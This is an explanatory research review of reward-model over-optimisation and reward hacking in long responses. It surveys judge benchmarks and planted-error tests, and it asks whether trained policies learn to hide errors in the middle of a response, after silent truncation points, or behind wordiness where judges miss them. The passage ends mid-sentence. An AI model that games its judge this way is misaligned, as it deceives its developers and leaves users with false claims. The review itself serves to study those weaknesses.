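# Reward-model over-optimisation on long responses: do policies exploit the errors that weak judges miss?

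## How models are trained against a judge, and what changes when responses are long

Reward-model over-optimisation can occur when developers train a language model against an automatic score. Higher scores go with better answers up to a point, but then the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This happens because the score is only a proxy for what people want from an answer, and training reinforces whatever raises it, whether by improving the answer or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

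A scoring system that works well on a two-sentence reply may miss a false claim on the fourth page of a report, and a model trained on its scores is then not penalised for that claim. Researchers have plenty of evidence that models exploit weak scoring in general, but they know much less about whether errors become concentrated in the parts of a long response that the scoring covers worst.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does. The policy is the language model being trained, which produces responses to prompts. A judge is anything that scores those responses, whether a person, a language model instructed to grade them, or a reward model, which is a model whose scores the training tries to raise.

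### From preferences to a score

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so the standard method relies on comparisons. In the sequence that Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. The model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many of these preference pairs, then train the language model, now called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model.

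The fitting step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference. If response A has the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting then minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

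loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

Most reward models of this sort are classifier reward models, which process a response once and output a single number. The usual design adds one small layer to a language model. This layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word), so the second page of a response can affect the score only through that state.

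The preference label also covers the whole response. It does not record which sentences decided the comparison, so the reward model learns whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones in its data, relevant or not. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can raise its score under such a model by apologising, without answering the question. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal.

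### Other kinds of judge

A generative judge is a language model that writes out its score, or its choice between responses, as text. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that asks the judge for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tells it not to let the length of the responses influence it. Much of the appeal is that these judges are cheap. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Bias is the worse problem for over-optimisation, because random mistakes tend to average out over many training examples, while the policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

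A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of weighted criteria, written for one prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric's ten criteria include naming exactly five artefacts, choosing each from a different culture and period, and briefly describing the significance of each. Accuracy is mentioned only once, in a criterion about clear and well-organised writing. A response with five well-described artefacts and an invented history for one of them could still score well.

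Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In the common version, annotators label every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict each label from the prompt and the steps so far. This gives much finer feedback, but it needs text that divides into steps that can be checked, such as a mathematical solution, so it mostly doesn't suit essays.

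All of these judges discard information. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat every judge as a lossy compression of what people want, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument, can get the same score. A judge has a blind spot when it misses one kind of error, or errors in one part of a response, more often than others.

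### From a score to a changed policy

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, but it still favours responses that the judge overrates, and there are more of these to find when n is larger.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. One common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the judge gives them the rewards r_1 to r_G. Each response then receives an advantage:

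A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Suppose four responses earn 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.24, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces all the tokens in the highest-scoring response with a weight of 1.34, including any that belong to a false sentence. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens each. It also describes a variant for process reward models, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it.

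Developers usually add a brake. They measure how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, using the KL divergence:

KL = average of [log π(y) − log π_start(y)] over responses y from the policy π.

The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero when both give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model would rarely produce. It also tends to grow with length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Training maximises the reward minus some multiple of the KL divergence. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it also has a KL divergence, equal to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand.

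### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation

Detecting over-optimisation requires a second score, more trusted than the one used in training, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the same responses with the gold model. The proxy's score is the proxy reward, and the gold model's score is a reference reward, used only to check whether gains in the proxy reward are real.

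Proxy rewards kept going up. Gold scores rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the average gold score of the starting policy set to zero, two curves described the gold score R well:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, a larger α means more real improvement from optimisation, and a larger β means that further optimisation reduces it faster. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so a policy that goes twice as far as the peak loses its entire gain. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small d. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran n = 60,000.

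Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with two ways a proxy fails. Any high score is partly luck, which makes real gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but this alone would not make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They add in a footnote that they had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this account, as a better reward model should stay accurate further from its training data. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not lead to a better one, although the team warns that this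 result may depend on their settings.

Scores on individual prompts change less smoothly than the averages. One question in the study is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). With thirty thousand, it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The team acknowledges that the experiment measures only the gap between proxy and gold scores, not any gap between gold scores and what people want.

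Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at raising the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy reward is not quite the same as the goal.

The hump also appears without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization and related methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall when GPT-4 compared these policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human ones. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted their data well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so we can be more confident in the shape than in the exact formula.

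These results provide little evidence about long responses. Summaries of Reddit posts are short, and the answers Gao and colleagues print are mostly a single sentence. The curves show that optimisation against a fixed, imperfect judge can become harmful, but they have no term for response length or for where in a response an error occurs.

### What length changes

Earlier benchmarks for reward models used responses of tens to hundreds of tokens, according to *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026). In the new benchmark, preferred responses average about 3,200 tokens, and the longest is over 36,000. The paper lists coherence, consistency of information and overall structure as what makes long text hard to judge.

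Long responses are harder to judge partly because they make more claims. A short answer may make three factual claims and a long report a hundred, and a judge that reads the response once and outputs one number has to account for all of them. The number of pairs of claims that could contradict each other grows even faster, from 45 pairs for ten claims to 4,950 for a hundred. Contradictory claims may also be several pages apart, and a judge can find each passage acceptable without noticing that they can't both be true.

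The judge also gives the whole response a single score. When the response is one sentence, a low score shows fairly directly what was wrong. In a response of 5,000 tokens, one error changes the score slightly if at all, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage equally to the good paragraphs and the bad one. The training signal for any particular sentence is therefore weak even when the judge detects an error in it. When the judge misses the error, the sentence is reinforced or discouraged according to how the rest of the response scored.

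A reward model can also give a response a higher score just for being long. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-n selection, gives one example in which a reward model placed a wrong answer to a mathematical problem at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored. The answer was wordy, went through several steps of reasoning and ignored the required format. The paper suggests that mistaking wordiness for quality in this way matters most at large n, where more elaborate responses are available to choose from.

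### Three separate claims

The worry about long responses combines three claims, and they need different evidence.

- Detection: judges miss errors in long responses, and miss them more often at some positions than at others. (The position of an error is how far into the response it stands, as a share of the length or in tokens from the start.)
- Exploitation: policies trained against weak judges learn to raise their scores in ways that do not make the responses better.
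- Placement: policies come to put errors, or to leave them, where the judge does not notice them.

To test whether a judge detects errors, researchers can plant them in finished texts without training a model. Huang and colleagues did this and found that an error's position affects the judge's accuracy. Testing whether a policy exploits the judge's mistakes requires a trained policy and a reference reward, as in Gao's experiment. To test whether training shifts errors to places where the judge is weak, researchers must also record where the errors occur before and after training and compare those positions with the judge's weak spots.

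Even if a judge misses more errors in some parts of a response and a policy exploits that judge, the policy may not learn to put its errors in those parts. Suppose a judge catches nine in ten errors in the opening of a response but only half of those in the middle. An error in the middle then lowers the score less on average. Training can act on that difference only if the policy's own responses vary in where their errors fall, and only if the effect on the score is distinguishable from everything else that changes it. A policy that can gain more by writing longer responses or covering more points on a rubric may exploit its judge thoroughly without changing where its errors fall. A cluster of errors in the parts where the judge misses more errors wouldn't show that training moved them there, since the model may have made most of its errors there before it was trained against the judge.

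Training can leave errors where a judge misses them without the policy learning to put them there. If training removes the errors that the judge catches and spares the rest, the surviving errors will mostly be ones the judge misses. A count of errors after training could look the same if the policy had instead learned where its judge is weak and moved its errors there.

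## Where judges of long responses miss errors

Some studies measure how often judges pick the better of several long responses. These studies show how reliable a judge is overall, but not which errors it misses. To find those, researchers test judges on responses with planted errors.

### How often judges pick the better response

Long-form RewardBench, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, tests judges on five kinds of task. The team took prompts from existing collections, gathered answers from more than 15 language models and discarded any shorter than 200 tokens.

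| Subset | Prompts | Average length of preferred response (tokens) | Best classifier | Best generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 227 | 1,463 | 87.5% | 58.0% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 239 | 995 | 77.5% | 71.9% |
| Chat | 332 | 2,286 | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Writing | 328 | 2,779 | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 458 | 6,182 | 78.7% | 90.2% |

Language models also produced most of the labels. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. The team then chose a preferred response and three that had scored lower, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the preferred response was better than all three. In mathematics, the label depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and each correct solution is paired with one incorrect solution. Random guessing would therefore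 score 25% on the first four subsets, 50% on mathematics and about 32% overall.

The best judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, scored 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4%). It is a classifier reward model with only 3 billion parameters, while the other two are generative judges. Its lead depends on question answering, where it and a larger classifier from the same series scored above 85% and no other judge in the main results passed 62%. Both classifiers were weak on answers from retrieved documents, at about 57%. Generative judges did best on mathematics, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the judges' ability to work through a solution before giving a verdict.

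The generative judges got these scores by comparing all the responses to a prompt at once. When they had to score each response separately, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%. They often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie with the preferred response as a mistake. Ties also matter in training because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of responses. If a judge gives every response in the group a 7, it provides no signal, even if one of them contains an invented fact.

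The 74.9% doesn't measure how much length reduces judges' accuracy. The three leading judges scored 74.9%, 72.3% and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, an earlier benchmark with much shorter responses. These similar scores give no sign that length lowers accuracy, but they don't rule it out, because the two benchmarks use different prompts and labels. Preferred responses in the long-form benchmark are also about 470 tokens longer on average than rejected ones, so a judge biased towards length would get some answers right for that reason alone.

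### Agreement with human experts

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that testing judges against labels from other language models is circular, because a judge could do well by sharing the biases of the models that made the labels. The objection has some merit, although GPT-4o, which scored the responses for the labels, reached only 60.9% on the benchmark. The objection does not apply to the mathematics subset, because its labels come from checking answers.

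LongJudgeBench relies on human annotators with relevant expertise, and its texts average about 9,250 tokens. Its 1,944 test cases come from six datasets, two of research reports and one each of scientific surveys, creative writing, worked solutions and medical reviews. Depending on the dataset, the judge scores a single text, chooses between two or ranks several. For worked solutions, the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is correct. For the other datasets, the benchmark converts the judge's output into pairwise preferences and counts how many match the experts' preferences.

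If the experts rate two reports equally, the judge must do the same, and if the experts see a small difference, a tie from the judge counts as wrong. Chen and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline of 50%, which is too high when a judge can choose among three outcomes. A judge also loses the point when the input exceeds its limit or when it refuses to give a score.

The team ran each judge with no extra help, with a rubric, with a reference (such as a correct answer or an expert-written report), and with both. The creative-writing dataset has no references, so the averages below exclude it.

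| Judge | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 53.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 47.4% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
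| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |
| Average | 52.6% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

References helped most where they largely settled the question. On worked solutions, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7% when the judge had the correct answer. Rubrics raised accuracy on one of the research-report datasets from 54.8% to 70.8%, but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. On average, judges did slightly worse with both a reference and a rubric than with a reference alone.

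The effect of length on judges' accuracy varied by dataset. Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without extra help. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, peaked in the second-shortest group on one set of research reports, and showed no consistent decline on creative writing and medical reviews.

In one of their examples, the judge's mistake had little to do with where the error appeared in the response. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered general points about simulation software, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, a response of about 14,000 tokens described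 the wrong technology with a similar name, and the same judge gave it 8.85 against a human score of 5.37. Both responses looked thorough, and a policy trained on scores like these could be rewarded for looking thorough without having to hide its errors.

LongJudgeBench is a better guide to overall quality than to the false claims that judges miss. In its largest dataset, which contains 640 research reports, annotators rated structure, presentation and bias but did not try to verify every factual claim.

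Judges also struggle with answers of only a paragraph or so. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,323 comparisons between answers of similar quality, each with an expert-checked reference. Annotators could prefer either answer or call a tie. People with doctorates agreed with the final labels 79.9% of the time. The best automatic judge in the main results, OpenAI's o1-mini, agreed 60.9% of the time, and GPT-5 reached 62.5% in a separate comparison. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels 47.7% of the time. Judges rarely recognised ties. GPT-4o, which was best at it, identified only 9.2% of ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese.

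Fan and colleagues found that the most common mistakes of o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were failing to pick out an answer's key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false information. So judges would probably miss some of the same errors in a short answer that they miss in a long report. Measuring an effect of position requires separating it from these errors.

### Errors planted at known positions

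Huang and colleagues tested whether judges notice errors in long responses, using what they call a needle-in-a-haystack test. They took 100 prompts from their benchmark, leaving out mathematics, where an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 answered each prompt at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team then made pairs of copies of these answers, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase in one copy and a sound counterpart at the same position in the other. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text. Since the two copies are otherwise identical, a judge that reliably prefers the sound one must be reacting to the insertion.

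Huang and colleagues tested two judges. One of them, GPT-4o, was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as responses grew. It caught errors near the beginning and end more often than errors in the middle. Huang and colleagues connect this pattern with the "lost in the middle" effect, described in 2023, in which language models often make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long input than in between.

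The other judge was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a classifier reward model. Its accuracy held up much better as responses grew longer, but it depended strongly on where the error was and was highest for errors near the end of the response.

If a policy learned to place its errors where these judges miss them, it would put them in the middle of the response when trained against GPT-4o, and earlier in the response when trained against the classifier. Neither judge was weakest at the end, so errors concentrated in the last quarter of a response would not fit this pattern.

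It is unclear why the classifier favours late text. Huang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to give more weight to the later part of the input because they train on pairs that share a prompt and differ only after it. That would explain why a classifier gives more weight to the response than to the prompt, but not why it favours the end of the response. Another possibility is that text near the last token has more influence on the score because the classifier computes the score there. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

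The study tested only two judges, both from 2024, and the paper presents their results as heat maps without a table of the figures. It is also unclear how many errors each pair contains. According to the text, one error is inserted for every thousand tokens, so a response of 8,000 tokens should contain eight. But 100 prompts at eight lengths with two types of error would then give only 1,600 pairs, and the paper reports 7,200. That figure equals 2 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8), which would result if each pair contained one error and each response supplied one pair for every thousand tokens, with the error in a different place each time.

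Each pair more plausibly contains one error, because a pair with eight errors would have no single error position to plot. If so, GPT-4o's decline with length may come partly from dilution, since a single false sentence makes up a much smaller share of an 8,000-token response than of a 1,000-token one. There would also be only about 100 pairs for each combination of length, position and error type. That gives a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between neighbouring cells of the heat maps could easily be noise.

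The test also records only which copy the judge preferred, so a classifier passes even if it scores the sound copy just a thousandth of a point higher. In training, the responses in a group differ in many other ways, and a penalty that small would barely affect which ones the update reinforces. A judge can therefore do well on the needle test and still offer little protection against the errors it detects.

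### Financial documents and clinical notes

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives broader but less controlled evidence on where in a document models miss errors. The researchers planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses. GPT-4o generated the errors and five financial experts checked them. Some were simple, like the date "February 30", while others were contradictions between distant passages. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

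The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 48.3%. F1 combines precision, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall, the share of real errors that the model reports. Two finance students who reviewed a sample of 100 documents scored 63.6%, so the task is hard for people as well. GPT-4o scored 52.3% on errors that can be found with general knowledge alone, and 38.0% on errors that can be found only by calculating or comparing passages.

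He et al. then divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an end and compared nine models, not including GPT-4o. Six of the nine scored lowest on errors in the middle, including Qwen3-14B, which scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. Seven scored highest on errors at the end. The exceptions included GPT-3.5-turbo, which did best in the middle, and GPT-4o-mini, which found errors only at the end. Several scores were so low that the order may be due to chance.

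This is roughly the pattern that GPT-4o showed in the needle test, and again the end is not the weak point. The financial documents are less suitable for isolating the effect of position, because different parts of a prospectus hold different kinds of information and probably contain different kinds of errors, and a contradiction between the first page and the last has no single position. The effect of length is similarly hard to separate from the type of document. The best F1 score was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents but also have very different content.

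A judge can also find the right sentence but fail to tell whether it is true or false. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Most models, when they failed, usually reported an error in both notes. In one dataset, the models pointed to the erroneous sentence in an average of 70% of these failed pairs, compared with about 13% for picking a sentence at random. A policy would gain very little by moving such an error elsewhere in the response, since the judge's weakness is with the subject matter rather than the error's position.

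### When the judge never receives the ending

Every judge has a limit on how much text it can process. If the software cuts off whatever exceeds that limit, nothing after the cut can affect the score. For example, if a judge accepts 4,096 tokens, including a 96-token prompt, it receives only the first 4,000 tokens of a 6,000-token response and misses the last third. Two responses with the same first 4,000 tokens then get the same score, even if one ends with a sound conclusion and the other with invented figures.

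Real responses can exceed these limits. The longest response in Long-form RewardBench is over the 32,768-token limit of the Qwen models used by He and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report that some judges failed because the texts, references and rubrics together no longer fitted. Those judges returned no valid score, which developers can notice and fix. Silent truncation is more dangerous because the score looks normal. A judge cannot catch errors in text that has been cut, but there does not seem to be a published case of a policy trained against a judge that silently lost the endings of responses.

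In the mathematical training runs described in *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens on the policy's own output discouraged long responses, because a response that hit the limit before reaching its final answer could not reliably earn a reward. The policy initially overran in about a tenth of cases, and did so less often as training went on. When a judge cuts off its input, the policy has no such reason to be brief, because it can write past the cutoff and its score doesn't depend on whether the extra text is true.

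Reward models may also learn little about the ends of responses from their training data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of each response in preference data, then tested them on complete responses from RewardBench. With one popular dataset, accuracy was 75.9% after training on whole responses, 75.9% with the first half and 76.4% with the first 40%. It fell to 70.0% with the first third and 69.9% with the first quarter. Although training on the first half left overall accuracy unchanged, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose. Reward models trained on answers written by people showed a similar overall pattern.

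In these datasets, then, the opening of a response is usually enough to predict which one people preferred, so training on them puts little pressure on a reward model to learn to judge the rest. This effect is weaker than a cut-off, because the reward model still processes the ending and its score may change in response, as the Skywork classifier's clearly did in the needle test. RewardBench responses average only about 195 tokens, so the experiment does not show what a reward model learns from the second half of a long report.

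Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a policy trained directly on preference pairs. Its per-token KL divergence from its starting model was high at the beginning of a response and much lower later on. This may be partly because both models were continuing the same opening, which leaves less room to differ. Still, if training mostly changes how responses begin, later errors may survive because training hardly affected them.

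### What makes long-form judges better

Training on longer responses helps some judges. Huang and colleagues built 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained classifiers and generative judges on each group. The generative judges tended to do better on Long-form RewardBench after training on longer responses. The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they trained on, so they may not need long examples to judge long responses.

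*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the response may be short but the judge has to check it against a long document. When choosing between two responses, judges that did well with less than 1,000 tokens of context fell below 50% accuracy at around 4,000 tokens. The judges often did not follow the required output format or wrote explanations that contradicted their own verdicts, so some of the drop was not due to poor judgement in the ordinary sense.

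To train better judges, the team needed reliable verdicts on very long documents, which even strong models struggle to produce. They picked out the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the response against only those. They then restored the rest of the text and trained the judge to reach the same verdict from the full document. A further round of training rewarded explanations that agreed with the verdict. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on their benchmark from 31.3% to 43.9%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. Even the improved judge was not very reliable, since random guessing would score 37.5%.

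Training a model to find errors produced a larger gain in the financial study. He et al. trained Qwen3-14B on about 18,000 passages, roughly half of them with a planted error, and its F1 score rose from 43.2% to 53.9%. Its F1 score on statements that contradicted each other rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. The training and test errors came from the same procedure, so the improvement could be smaller on errors that a policy makes by itself.

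Fan and colleagues improved a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the English part of their benchmark went from 53.3% to 60.6% with a more structured prompt, and to 68.6% after training. They trained it on that part of the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on other questions. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* tests a judge as the source of rewards for GRPO. The judge, PrefBERT, was trained on human-style quality ratings of answers from several sentences to a paragraph long. People preferred the responses of policies trained with PrefBERT to those of policies trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore, which measure how closely a response resembles a reference text. Both are weak baselines, and the comparison did not include responses of several thousand tokens.

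Letting a judge reason before it answers has mixed effects. In the financial study, reasoning raised the F1 score of Qwen3-8B from 17.4% to 40.0%. On LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B did worse with thinking than without it in all four settings. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge can find a wrong total by checking the figures but can't rank two essays as an expert would that way.

Giving the judge one piece of the text at a time is an obvious remedy for errors lost in the middle, but it produced far more false alarms when He et al. tried it with several Qwen-based models, asking them to look for all types of error at once. Average recall rose from 28% to 38%, while precision fell from 37% to 15%. The models also could no longer compare passages in different pieces. A policy trained against such a judge would lose reward for many true statements.

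## Where long responses go wrong without any exploitation

Language models make errors in long responses even when nobody has trained them against a weak judge, and the errors are often more common later in the response. *FActScore* (2023), which checks generated biographies one fact at a time, found this pattern in every model it tested. It suggested that models tend to start with facts that are common in their training data, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes may lead to later ones.

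The models in this section show that errors can cluster late in a response before a new round of training begins, so any claim about what that training did has to account for the errors that were already there. Most of these models had already had some training on human preferences, so they do not show how a model would write without any influence from a judge.

### Where the errors fall

Summaries are convenient for studying where errors occur in a response because researchers can check each statement against a source document. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia articles averaged about 750 to 925 words. The researchers split each summary into short factual statements and used a separate model to estimate how strongly each source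 sentence supported each statement. Each statement's score was the highest of these estimates. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

These are the results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles, averaged over the eight document lengths and put on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
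| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.5 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 82.1 |

(The paper's main text gives GPT-4o mini's figures under Llama's name. The table follows the appendix.)

For three of the four models, the last fifth of the summary scored 7 to 8 points below the average of the other four fifths, while Mistral showed almost no drop. If we read the scores as rough percentages of supported statements, about 34% of Llama's statements in the last fifth were unsupported, compared with 26% in the rest of the summary.

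The last fifth of Llama's output also scored below the average of the rest on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, at every document length. But in five of these 24 cases, the first fifth scored even lower.

Yang and colleagues describe the problem as more severe in long summaries, but their figures are mixed. Llama's average drop was 6.6 points in short summaries, which had a target of 100 to 200 words, and 8.3 in long ones. GPT-4o mini's drop was smaller in long summaries, at 8.4 points compared with 9.7 in short ones. Mistral's was 4.8 points in short summaries and nearly zero in long ones.

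The scoring method may also exaggerate the drop. An accurate closing sentence that combines several parts of a document would get a low score if no single source sentence supported it. But the team excluded summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which models often produced when asked to write at length, so the results leave out some of the worst long outputs.

Errors rise more steeply in image descriptions. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examined 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. About 4.1% of the objects mentioned in a caption's first claim were not in the image. This rose to 6.8% for the second claim, 9.7% for the third and 17.9% for the fourth and later claims. LLaVA-1.5 learned from example answers rather than from a reward model's scores, so reward hacking is an unlikely explanation.

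Accuracy also falls when a model has to answer several questions at once. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 models 600 queries that each asked for five facts. Accuracy was 51.3% for the first fact requested and 30.1% for the fifth. Almost all the models did better when asked the same questions one at a time. Some of the decline from the first fact to the fifth could still come from the questions, if later ones tended to ask for more obscure details.

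Errors do not always become more common towards the end of a response. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of Llama-3.1-8B's answers of up to 12 claims. In long stories by eight models, *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions of earlier facts tended to appear 40% to 60% of the way through. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also missed more planted errors in the middle than elsewhere. A policy trained against it could therefore seem to have learned to put contradictions in the middle, even if training had not changed where they occur.

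### Three explanations for errors in longer answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, in versions of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. They split each biography into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia did not support it. This method agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 sampled facts.

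Precision, the share of facts that were supported, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The extra material is less reliable than these averages suggest. If the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, and a 500-word biography consists of the 100-word version plus 400 new words, then the precision of the new part is (5 × 90.5 − 94.5) / 4 = 89.5%. Its error rate is therefore 10.5%, nearly double the 5.5% of the short version.

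Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. One false claim might lead to others, the growing text might itself make the model less accurate, or the model might run out of facts it knows well.

#### Errors that propagate

In the biographies, an unsupported fact made the next one only slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), and the effect had disappeared two facts later. The team also altered the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but over everything after the first sentence it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors propagate weakly and briefly. However, altering the first sentence was a mild test, since little else in a biography depends on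 the exact date of birth.

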